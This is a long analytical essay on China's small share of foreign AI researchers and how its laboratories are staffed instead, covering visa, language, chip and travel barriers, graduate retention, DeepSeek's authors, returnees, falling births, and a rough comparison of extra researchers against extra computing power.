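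China's internet regulator said the measures were aimed at illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The consultancy Trivium saw them as a sign of "just how serious China is" about stopping transfers of important technology.

The rules are more worrying for people from Taiwan, whom China considers its own citizens. Taiwan's government has warned them to take extra care, and one of its officials specifically mentioned the wording on export controls. Taiwan has many AI researchers who speak Mandarin and so would not face the main barrier to working on the mainland. The warning could therefore deter some of China's most suitable recruits.

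A separate set of travel limits is informal, and outsiders know about it only from anonymous sources. It began at DeepSeek in early 2026. By May, officials were requiring top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba to get approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies were asking leading researchers to hand over their passports.

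In September, Bloomberg reported that the travel limits now applied to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, and that these relatives needed approval even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk noted in its summary that this was not a complete travel ban, and it was unclear whether every restricted employee's family was affected. One cause of the limits was Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots. The Chinese government blocked the deal in April.

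InternetUA's summary of the same report describes these as limits on Chinese citizens. A foreigner at Alibaba could presumably still fly to a conference, though perhaps without the Chinese colleagues who co-wrote the paper. A foreigner married to a Chinese colleague in a sensitive job would have more reason to worry.

The travel limits deter Chinese researchers living abroad much more than they deter foreigners, because Chinese researchers could lose their freedom to travel if they came home to an important post. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious people might leave China earlier in their careers to avoid the limits, and heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* also warned that the policy could backfire.

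Moving may be easier for senior people than for junior ones. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, expects elite researchers and founders to keep the contacts and money they need to cross borders, and students and mid-career engineers to move less.

### Which barriers matter most?

Chinese returnees face the same internet controls, chip shortages and long hours as foreigners, and stricter travel limits. Still, more than a thousand scientists returned in 2022. The shared barriers may reduce the number who come from both groups, but they cannot by themselves explain why so many more returnees come than foreigners. Returnees differ from foreigners mostly in that they speak Mandarin, have family in China and, as citizens, do not need permission to stay.

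Hong Kong is under Chinese sovereignty, yet its universities recruit heavily from abroad. They teach and do research mainly in English, most foreign websites work there, and foreigners can normally apply for permanent residence after seven years. This suggests that language and everyday conditions deter more people from moving to the mainland than a general fear of the Chinese state does. The comparison is not conclusive, because Hong Kong also differs from the mainland in its taxes, salaries and courts.

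Like China, Japan and South Korea have difficult working languages and a reputation for long hours. Yet about 3 percent of Japan's population and 5 percent of South Korea's were foreign at the end of 2024. Most of those people were not researchers, but the figures show that a country with a difficult language can have a larger share of foreign residents than China does.

| Barrier | Main effect | Shared with Japan and South Korea? | Could a visa or grant change it? |
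|---|---|---|---|
| Working language | Deters people and limits promotion | Yes | Hardly |
| Internet controls | Irritates people already there | No | No |
| Scarce permanent residence | Makes people leave | To a lesser extent | Yes, if the visa led to residence |
| Long hours | Deters people and makes them leave | Yes | No |
| Limits on advanced chips | Deters people who train large models | No | No |
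| Schools and partners' jobs | Deters families | Partly | Largely |
| American rules on Chinese programmes | Deters people who want to return | No | No |
| Security law and travel limits | Deters, mainly Chinese citizens abroad | No | No |

Counting foreign-origin NeurIPS authors in Japan and South Korea would be the best test of how much the barriers specific to China matter. If foreign-origin researchers also made up only 2 or 3 percent of the elite researchers there, those barriers would look less important. Carnegie's published takeaways do not include these counts.

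### Do Chinese employers want them?

Foreign researchers also need a job offer, and Chinese employers may not be looking very hard for them, because they can choose from a large supply of researchers trained in China. A Chinese company that hires its first foreigner has to arrange a work permit and hold some meetings in English, which it has little reason to do if a Chinese candidate is just as good. The extra work per foreigner falls once a team has several, but few Chinese teams have that many.

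The government's growing concern about leaks may make companies even less willing to hire foreign researchers. Officials now treat leading AI engineers as strategic assets, and a foreign employee can take knowledge home more easily than a Chinese colleague who needs permission to travel. No company has said publicly that it avoids foreigners for this reason.

Universities seem keener than companies to recruit foreigners. According to Justin, Tsinghua has places for foreign doctoral students but few applicants. Weak demand may therefore explain why companies have few foreigners, while universities struggle to attract them. If so, an easier visa would bring more foreigners into Chinese universities but make little difference at companies like DeepSeek.

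## How does China staff its AI laboratories without them?

China relies mainly on people who earned all their degrees there. They probably make up a little over four fifths of its elite AI researchers. Most of the others are Chinese graduates who earned a further degree abroad and came back. These returnees are disproportionately important because some of them run the companies and laboratories where the rest work.

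The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* applied MacroPolo's method to 600 random papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. About three fifths of the authors with a Chinese first degree continued their studies in China, so at most two fifths took a further degree abroad. Of those who did, 28 percent were back in China, or about 11 percent of all Chinese-origin authors. Since 68 percent of Chinese-origin authors work in China, returnees make up an estimated one in six of them.

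In Carnegie's larger sample, the same proportions would give about 670 returnees and 3,400 people with only Chinese degrees. The number of returnees may be lower, because some of the two fifths are still studying abroad or never took a further degree. But the estimate also leaves out people who worked or spent a year abroad without earning a degree, and DeepSeek seems to have many of them.

### More graduates, and more who stay

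The table covers graduates of Chinese universities in the three editions of the talent study. The 2019 figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang. In the last two rows, the 2022 and 2025 figures are calculated from Carnegie's figures and KrASIA's figure for the Chinese-origin share of researchers in the United States. The ranges reflect the two published versions of the American share in 2022.

| Percent | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
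|---|---|---|---|
| All authors with a first degree from China | 29 | 46 | 57 |
| Of these, working in China | 37 | 57 | 69 |
| Of these, working in the United States | 56 | 34–38 | 25 |
| Of these, working elsewhere | 7 | 5–9 | 6 |

The larger supply of graduates and the higher retention rate contributed about equally to China's gains after 2022. The growth in supply alone, with retention still at 57 percent, would have raised the share of the sample working in China by about 6 points, and higher retention alone would have raised it by nearly 6. Together they account for almost all of the rise in that share from The Information's figure of 27.1 percent to 40.6 percent.

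China's AI laboratories draw their researchers from a fairly small group of universities. Nine of the ten institutions where the most 2025 authors earned their first degrees are in China, according to The Economist. Tsinghua accounts for 4 percent of all authors, compared with 1 percent for MIT, the leading American university. These universities are also major employers. The Carnegie Endowment ranks Peking University first among institutions for AI talent, a position Google held in 2022. Another ranking, by the data project AI World and cited by KrASIA, puts Tsinghua first, Google second and Peking University third.

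New AI degrees explain little of this so far. China's Ministry of Education approved the first 35 bachelor's programmes in AI in 2019, and hundreds of universities have since added one. Most students in the first intake graduated in 2023, so they were only about two years into postgraduate study when the 2025 papers were due. Nearly all the older researchers must have studied established subjects such as computer science, mathematics and automation. The new programmes could produce many more researchers by the end of the decade, although having many programmes doesn't guarantee that they are good.

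China began expanding doctoral training earlier. Its universities awarded 53,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022, compared with 45,000 in America, according to the National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators* (2026). Foreign students received 39 percent of the American doctorates in 2023. At that rate, about 27,000 of the 2022 American doctorates went to citizens and permanent residents, roughly half the Chinese total. Three quarters of the foreign recipients said they intended to stay in America, which makes up much of the difference.

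China's research workforce is also young. The Economist cites a Digital Science estimate that students make up 47 percent of AI researchers in China and about 30 percent in the West. Whether students are counted may explain why press reports of Digital Science's data give such different totals for China. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* gives 30,000 active researchers and mentions students separately, while the 51,000 quoted by 凤凰网 probably includes them. Subtracting 47 percent from 51,000 leaves about 27,000, which is close to the Times Higher Education figure.

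### Lead authors

Counting all authors can favour countries with large teams, since a paper with twenty names adds more people than one with four. Counting only lead authors avoids this. The lead author of a machine-learning paper normally did most of the work and is often a doctoral student.

The Economist found that, for the first time, more papers at NeurIPS 2025 had lead authors based in China than in the United States or in Europe. China's lead over America in the wider count is therefore unlikely to be just a result of long author lists. Chinese universities also did well in a ranking from another AI conference in 2026. Tsinghua came first both in papers with any author from the university and in first-author papers, with 174 of the latter, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Zhejiang University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University came next in the first-author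 ranking.

The Economist warns that Chinese researchers may have more reason to submit papers to NeurIPS. Chinese universities often expect people seeking promotion to publish at top conferences, and Chinese companies publish more of their work than the secretive American laboratories do. Counting lead authors does not correct for this. If these incentives have grown since 2019, some of the rise in both supply and retention reflects who submits papers rather than where people live.

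### Why do more of them stay?

Ma and Yang suggest that the retention rate likely rose because graduates can find jobs more easily in China's AI industry and have more difficulty getting into the United States. Neither reason fits the timing perfectly. Retention rose 20 points between the 2019 and 2022 conferences and 12 points between 2022 and 2025, so the larger increase came before ChatGPT started the current boom in November 2022. The boom can explain only the later rise, although Chinese technology companies were already hiring AI researchers before it began.

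The pandemic probably contributed to the earlier one. In February 2020 the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China, and China introduced its own restrictions the next month. Students who would have started an American doctorate that autumn had a strong reason to enrol at home, and many of them would still have been studying in China in 2022.

The June 2020 proclamation also kept out graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the American government linked to China's military. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that it would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 percent of the Chinese students starting American graduate programmes in science and engineering. CSET had low confidence in the estimate because there were so many sources of uncertainty.

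A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the ban's effect. In 2022, 43 of every 100 Chinese-origin researchers worked abroad. If the ban had blocked 16 to 27 percent of them and all of those blocked had stayed in China, retention would have risen from 57 percent to between 64 and 69 percent. The top of that range would account for the whole increase. The real effect must have been smaller, because many of the 43 left China long before 2020, and the 2022 figure already included two years of the ban.

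The share of Chinese-origin researchers in countries other than China and America has stayed at about 6 or 7 percent since 2019, while the share in America has fallen by more than half. Nearly all of the shift has been towards China. People who wanted to leave China but could not enter America might have tried Britain, Canada or Singapore instead, so the shift suggests that staying at home has become more attractive. However, some students may have found it too late or too expensive to apply elsewhere.

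Jobs explain only part of that attraction. Many of the people in the study are doctoral students, who chose a supervisor and a university rather than an employer. The rise of Tsinghua and Peking University probably mattered more to them than salaries at Alibaba. Jobs better explain the choices of people who have finished their studies. The Economist spoke to early-career researchers who had recently moved back from America or had moved between the two countries. Some still thought America had the better research environment, and some complained about competition and long hours in China. But on balance, they preferred China because of the job market, the interesting work and being near their families.

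American suspicion has also discouraged people without formally excluding them. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Some of the Chinese engineers and researchers they interviewed described customs officers searching people's phones and laptops.

The recent fall in student visas came too late to affect the 2025 figures. The number of Chinese students in America had been slipping since the pandemic, reaching about 277,000 in the 2023–24 academic year, according to Higher Ed Dive, an American education news site, which notes that China also has fewer people of college age. The sharp drop came in 2025, when the number of visas issued to Chinese students fell by 28 percent (Alexander, 2026, *International enrollment in American higher ed declined in 2025*). The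 number fell by more than a third in the summer months, when most new students apply, according to Caixin's *U.S. Student Visas for Chinese and Indian Nationals Plummet Under Trump* (2026). Most of these students would have started their courses after the deadline for NeurIPS 2025.

China's limits on travel by AI staff can explain little of the rise in retention either. Business Standard mentioned reports in 2025 that the authorities had restricted travel for some DeepSeek employees, but officials extended the limits to other private companies only in 2026. The limits could raise or lower retention in future editions.

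Comparing graduates of different Chinese universities would be one way to separate the two explanations. The 2020 ban affects graduates of universities with strong military links, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, much more than graduates of universities like Fudan. If retention rose by the same amount in both groups, the ban could not have been the main cause.

### More in China and more in America

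Carnegie found that a larger share of China's graduates now work in China, and that Chinese graduates also make up a larger share of researchers in the United States, by 4 percentage points. Both can be true because the first figure is a share of all Chinese-origin researchers and the second is a share of all researchers working in the United States.

The number of papers at NeurIPS more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. The table starts with 1,000 authors in 2022 and assumes that authors increased at the same rate as papers. It uses Carnegie's shares for the two countries and KrASIA's figure that 38 percent of researchers in America had a Chinese first degree in 2022, rising to 42 percent in 2025.

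| Authors | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authors | 1,000 | 2,180 | 2.2 times |
| First degree from China, working in China | 266 | 863 | 3.2 times |
| First degree from China, working in the United States | 176 | 313 | 1.8 times |
| First degree from elsewhere, working in the United States | 288 | 433 | 1.5 times |

The total number of Chinese-origin researchers has grown by a factor of 2.7. Their number grew in both countries, but much more slowly in the United States than in China, so China's retention rate rose. Chinese-origin researchers also make up a larger share of researchers in the United States, because their number there grew faster than that of other researchers.

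The second finding is less certain than the first. In The Economist's count for 2025, roughly 35 percent of the researchers in America were of Chinese origin, the same as the share with an American first degree. That is below the 38 percent reported for 2022, so the share may not have risen since then. It has almost certainly risen since 2019, when it was 27 percent. Even at 35 percent, the number of Chinese-origin researchers in America in the table would have grown by about half.

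### DeepSeek's researchers

DeepSeek is the best-studied example of how a Chinese AI company finds its staff. *Why China is winning in tech*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes its team as "entirely educated in China". The most detailed research, by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, suggests that the team's educational backgrounds are more mixed.

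*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, to study the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five major papers. OpenAlex records the institutions that researchers list on their papers, so the study could trace their careers over time, not just where they work now. The second edition, which the Hoover Institution published in June 2026, added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

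| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Chinese institutions only | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half of the authors with known careers had never listed an institution outside China, and that share barely changed as the team grew. Of the 49 in the first edition who went to America, 31 had an American affiliation for only a year, and nine for five years or more. About two thirds of the 49 ended up in China. In the second edition, 70 percent of everyone who had moved between countries ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in America were about as likely to return as the others.

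The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation, was the most common training ground. Fifty-three authors in the first edition had links to it or one of its institutes, compared with 21 for Peking University and 16 for Tsinghua.

A foreign affiliation isn't the same as a foreign degree, which may explain part of the disagreement with Brookings. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China. Zegart and Johnston list foreign affiliations for several of the same people, including time at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Michigan. Both could be right if those were research visits. "Educated in China" therefore fairly describes the core R1 team, even if some members spent time abroad, but not all 356 authors.

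Some of the foreign affiliations are probably mistakes. OpenAlex can assign papers to the wrong person because many Chinese researchers share a name. The American institutions in the first edition include Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel cell company and Creative Commons, which are unlikely employers for people building language models. The data also show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and America, but according to published accounts he studied at Zhejiang University and then ran a hedge fund in Hangzhou.

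OpenAlex probably changed its records between the first and second editions. The 31 people who appear on all seven papers must be the same 31 who appeared on all of the first five, since nobody could join that group later. In 2025, 14 of the 28 with known careers had never had an affiliation outside China, but in 2026 this was true of only ten of the 31. It is hard to believe that at least four of them went abroad for the first time in those fourteen months while also working on every paper. Changes to the records may also explain part of the rise in American affiliations from 24 to 30 percent.

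Merging the records of researchers who share a name usually adds foreign institutions, so the true share of DeepSeek authors who never left China is probably above 54 percent. It also adds other people's citations, which may explain part of the lead held by researchers with American ties, the most cited group in the second edition with an average of 4,108 citations each. But OpenAlex would also miss anyone who took a master's degree abroad but published nothing there, which would make the 54 percent too high.

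Not everyone in the study is a researcher. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model credits 197 people, of whom 30 worked only on labelling data and 17 on business and compliance. These 47 may well have less international experience than the scientists, and many would have no publications for OpenAlex to record.

The study found almost no sign of foreigners at DeepSeek. Four authors in the first edition had no record of studying or working in China, and some of them may also be errors, given the problems with names.

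### People who came back

Few Chinese AI researchers who settle in America return to China. Of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 to 2025, ten had moved to China and 87 were still at American institutions. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. With a sample of 100, the true share who moved to China could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent.

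Of the ten who returned, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities. Three of the 87 who stayed in America also founded companies, a much lower rate, but the numbers are too small to conclude much from the difference. People who plan to start a company or have been offered a professorship also have more reason to move back.

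Yang Zhilin shows how much one returnee can matter. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, he wrote several widely cited papers as lead author. Moonshot AI, which he founded in 2023, has raised more than a billion dollars, and some American start-ups build products on its Kimi models because they are cheap and open. In August 2026, Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as performing close to the best American models at a lower cost.

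Yang counts as one person in a talent study, the same as a first-year doctoral student with one paper. But he decides what a whole company works on, and he trained partly in one of America's best computer science departments. A company like his can hire hundreds of people who have never left China, as long as a few people at the top know how to direct them. Most returnees, though, will have far less influence than he does.

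*The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. The Economist found that 28 percent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree were back in China in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019.

These reports are more consistent with Sheehan and Zhuang's ten percent than they first appear. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample included only people who were in America in 2019, so it left out the 12 percent or so who had already returned. If a tenth of the remaining 88 percent went back over the next six years, about 21 percent of the original group would now be in China. The gap between 21 and 28 percent could mean that younger researchers, or those in countries other than America, are more likely to return.

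The number of returnees can also rise without people becoming more likely to return. The number of Chinese-origin authors working abroad nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, by the calculation in the table above. At the same rate of return, that would eventually mean nearly twice as many returnees.

Many more Chinese researchers would have to return from abroad to change where China gets most of its AI staff. Carnegie's sample includes about 1,830 Chinese-origin researchers abroad. If 10 percent of them returned over six years, China would gain about 180 people, equal to 4 percent of the elite researchers it already has. Higher retention among new graduates has a larger effect. If the return rate in The Economist's data had stayed at 12 percent, the overall retention rate in 2025 would have been about 62 percent instead of 68, still far above the roughly one-third The Economist found for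 2019.

It is also unclear whether AI researchers do better work after returning. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from Stanford's SCCEI, compares returnees with similar scientists who stayed in America, but does not cover AI. Returning chemists did better than those who stayed, returning life scientists did worse, and the results for physicists were mixed.

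### Laboratories abroad

Chinese companies can also employ foreign researchers without asking them to move to China. Baidu opened an AI laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2014 and hired Andrew Ng, then a Stanford professor, to lead its research. Huawei has AI researchers in Canada, Britain and France, and Tencent opened a laboratory near Seattle in 2017. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has AI research staff in Singapore and the United States.

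Chinese AI laboratories abroad avoid most of the barriers that keep foreigners out of China. Staff don't need a Chinese visa, and they can work in English, use Google and keep their children in the same schools. These laboratories also suit Chinese researchers who want to stay abroad, so most of their staff may not be foreigners.

The Carnegie study presumably counts a Canadian who works for Huawei in Montreal as a researcher in Canada, so Chinese companies could employ more foreigners than the estimated hundred or so in China.

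As a rough check, The Economist puts about 37 percent of top researchers in "Chinese organisations". People with a Chinese first degree who work in China make up about 35 percent of its sample, which leaves about 2 percent for everyone else in those organisations. Allowing for rounding, that is between 3 and 9 percent of the researchers in Chinese organisations, a little more than Carnegie's 2 or 3 percent for researchers in China. The difference could come from overseas laboratories, if The Economist counted them as Chinese, or from missing degree records. Either way, the laboratories abroad do not seem to employ enough people at this level to change the overall picture.

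Overseas laboratories are also a less secure source of staff than laboratories in China. Andrew Ng left Baidu in 2017, and Dario Amodei, who worked at its Californian laboratory early in his career, later co-founded Anthropic. An employee in California can join an American competitor without moving house. Host governments can also disrupt these laboratories. Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, cut more than 600 jobs in 2019 after the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist.

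## Does the shortage of foreign researchers limit China's AI?

The shortage probably slows China's AI a little, but much less than the country's lack of advanced chips does. By the rough calculation below, China's research would go about a quarter faster if it employed as many foreign researchers as the United States does, and more than three times as fast if it had fourteen times the computing power. Foreign researchers may matter more at the very top of the field, and could also matter more in the 2040s, when China will have far fewer young people to train.

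### A smaller generation of students

About 43 percent of the elite researchers in the Carnegie sample, or 4,380 people, earned their first degree outside China. China employs roughly 100 of them, or 2 percent. The United States employs about 26 percent of the researchers in the sample who earned their first degree outside America. China can do without most graduates from other countries while its own supply is growing, but the generation that supply comes from will soon get smaller.

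Births in China fell from 14.7 million in 2019 to 7.9 million in 2025, according to the Bank of Finland bulletin *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (BOFIT, 2026). Caixin's *China's Population Decline Accelerates as Births Hit Modern-Era Low in 2025* (2026) reports that births fell by 1.62 million in 2025 alone. The children born in 2025 will reach university age in 2043.

The number of university-age people will start to fall before then. *Optimization of educational assets stressed* (Zou, 2025) reports that China's education minister, Huai Jinpeng, expects it to peak in 2032. Caixin (2026) has it peaking at 91.26 million in 2034, then falling 31 percent to about 63 million by 2040. The two peaks may differ because the forecasters counted different ages. Neither projection involves much guesswork, since the 18-year-olds of 2040 were born in 2022 and few people move to China.

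The decline would affect AI laboratories later still, because most students need several years after starting university to publish at a conference like NeurIPS. It might not affect them at all. If the Carnegie sample is typical, about 14,700 authors at the 2025 conference had a first degree from a Chinese university, fewer than two for every 10,000 people of university age in China. With 31 percent fewer students, China could still produce as many authors if the share of students who become NeurIPS authors rose by 45 percent. The number of Chinese-origin authors grew much faster between 2022 and 2025 than any change in the student population could explain.

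China also has plenty of science students who could move into AI. It awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with half a million in the United States, according to 凤凰网.

But universities can't increase the number of people with very rare ability by opening more courses. If China already finds most of its best young mathematicians, it will find fewer as births fall. The decline will also be uneven. *Prediction of Higher Education-Age Population Changes at the Provincial Level in China* (Hu, Gong and Duan, 2026) warns that provinces differ in how their populations are changing and in the universities they have, which makes it harder for the system to adjust.

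### What do immigrant scientists add?

There seems to be no study of how much foreign researchers add to AI in China. The best evidence on immigrant scientists comes from other fields in the United States, and it is mixed.

*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, studies Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany for America. It compares patenting by American inventors in the émigrés' fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. Most of the increase came from new inventors entering those fields rather than established inventors patenting more.

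Shai Bernstein, Rebecca Diamond and colleagues studied modern inventors in *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* (2022), identifying immigrants by the age at which they received a Social Security number. Immigrants were 16 percent of inventors but produced 23 percent of patents. To measure their effect on colleagues, the team examined collaborators' output after an inventor died young, and found that it fell much more when the inventor was an immigrant. Including this effect, the team credited immigrants with 36 percent of American innovation.

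George Borjas and Kirk Doran had a less encouraging result in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). After Soviet mathematicians arrived in America in the early 1990s, Americans who worked on similar topics became less productive and more likely to move to weaker institutions. The newcomers' work made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased total output.

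One likely reason for the difference is that universities had a limited number of mathematics posts, so the newcomers competed with Americans for them. The number of AI jobs in China is growing, but chips are scarce, so a foreigner who joins a laboratory there may leave a colleague with less computing time.

The German chemists also brought knowledge that American industry lacked, whereas China already has thousands of people who know machine learning well. And a foreigner may help colleagues less in a team that works in Mandarin. For these reasons, the gains China is missing are probably smaller than 31 and 36 percent.

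Researchers who return to China from abroad also bring skills and contacts. By the earlier estimate, China has up to 670 elite researchers who returned with a foreign degree, nearly seven for every foreign-origin researcher. Ideas also spread through papers. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that Western researchers devised the neural network design behind today's models, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba have since changed how others in the industry work.

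Reading papers is a poor substitute for hiring researchers when the most valuable methods are secret. A researcher who leaves a leading American company can't lawfully hand over its secrets, but may know from experience which approaches are worth trying. As companies publish less, it hurts China more to have so few people who have worked at them. Returnees from American companies, such as Yao Shunyu, can fill some of that gap.

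### What have Chinese teams built without foreigners?

Chinese companies have kept fairly close to the best American models with almost entirely Chinese staff. The Carnegie Endowment notes that every few months an American laboratory releases a leading model and a Chinese model follows closely behind. The Chinese models are usually open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The Hoover Institution's research on DeepSeek's authors shows that the company built its models with almost no foreigners.

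This record is good evidence that China does not need many foreigners to stay within months of the leaders. It is weaker evidence that China could overtake them without many foreigners, because a laboratory that follows already knows that an approach can work. Some Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the answers of stronger American ones, a method called distillation. If they did, their models depend partly on the foreign researchers who built the American models.

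The gap may be about to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap at up to nine months and attributes it to export controls, China's still-developing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. None of these is a staff shortage, though the crackdown would matter less to a company that could make the same advances without distillation.

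Funding may also contribute to the gap. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Fortune (2026). These figures exclude state funding, which is important in China, but the difference is so large that Chinese researchers still look surprisingly productive.

### Does China lack the very best researchers?

A few exceptional researchers can matter more than hundreds of competent ones, so China could have a serious weakness that the total number of researchers doesn't show. The best available figures are from 2022, when MacroPolo separated a small group at the top of the field from the wider group of NeurIPS authors. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* reports the results, which again classify researchers by where they earned their first degree.

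| Percent | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All NeurIPS authors, 2022 | 47 | 18 |
| Top 2 percent of AI researchers, 2019 | 10 | 35 |
| Top 2 percent of AI researchers, 2022 | 26 | 28 |

Chinese universities had educated nearly half of all NeurIPS authors in 2022 but only about a quarter of the top 2 percent. Authors who had studied at American universities were almost three times as likely to be in that group as those who had studied at Chinese ones. China was catching up fast and, if the trend continued, has probably moved ahead since then. The Economist's finding that Chinese laboratories now have the most lead authors is consistent with that, although lead authors are not necessarily in the top 2 percent.

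These figures cover where people studied, not where they work, and many of China's best graduates work in America. Zhang (2025) describes a list of the world's top 100 AI researchers. Only 20 of them are based in the United States, and half of those are of Chinese descent. The list should not carry much weight, since it is hard to believe that so few of the best researchers are in America. But other evidence also suggests that the top researchers China is missing include many Chinese people who left, as well as foreigners who never came.

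"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", a famous AI paper, came out of work done in Beijing, which shows that a team based in China can produce a breakthrough. Kaiming He later went to MIT, but as of July 2025 two of his co-authors were working for Chinese companies, Zhang Xiangyu at Megvii and Ren Shaoqing at NIO.

One departure can still be a major loss. Fei-Fei Li, who left Sichuan for America, co-founded World Labs, which the chipmaker AMD recently bought for $8.2 billion, according to 凤凰网. AMD paid that for a whole company, not one person, but the company might never have existed without her.

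Foreigners could help at this level too. About five in six people live outside China, and some of them will be the next decade's best researchers. Recruiting even a handful would benefit China, but the Young Thousand Talents programme struggled to recruit the strongest candidates even among Chinese scientists.

### People or chips?

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its computing power in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running there, with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip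 analysts use as a standard unit.

Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed in depth, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

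China could make up for smaller sites by building more of them, but it would still need the chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still have less than half of Nvidia's output, which implies a gap of more than 200 to 1. The two estimates may cover different years or count chips differently.

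Smuggling would not solve the problem either. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which Huawei struggles to obtain. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei would have about as much memory as Nvidia, but Nvidia would get nine times as much computing power from each unit of memory.

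A simple formula helps to compare this gap with the shortage of foreigners. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

The Carnegie sample includes 4,170 researchers in China, 100 of them of foreign origin. If China had as many foreign-origin researchers as the United States (2,300), its research labour would be about 53 percent larger. The table shows the formula's results for this and some other changes.

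| Change in China | Increase in the input | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| 300 more foreign researchers | 7% more labour | 4% |
| As many foreign researchers as America | 53% more labour | 26% |
| Twice the computing power | 100% more computing | 37% |
| Fourteen times the computing power | 1,300% more computing | 228% |

The formula was not made for this purpose, so the results are only a rough guide. It treats all researchers as equally good, which understates the value of an outstanding recruit. It may also overstate the value of extra staff in a laboratory that is very short of chips, since researchers need to run experiments to find out which of their ideas work. The calculation also uses the gap between two data centres as a stand-in for the gap between two countries. Still, the difference between 26 and 228 percent is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were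 off by a good deal.

Talent can partly make up for a lack of chips. A good researcher may find a way to train the same model with half the computing power, and DeepSeek became famous for this kind of efficiency. Engineers who can design or manufacture chips might be even more useful to China than AI researchers, but the American export rules described earlier make it hard for China to recruit Americans for that work.

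If the United States sold China more chips, that would help China faster than any talent programme could. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### When AI does part of the research

The number of researchers will matter less if AI systems take over more of their work. The strongest evidence that this is happening comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

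The estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, because a company whose researchers become faster will also give them more computing power for experiments.

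Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. By this account, Anthropic probably could not have reached the same speed by hiring any number of people, because ten people do not do ten times as much useful work as one.

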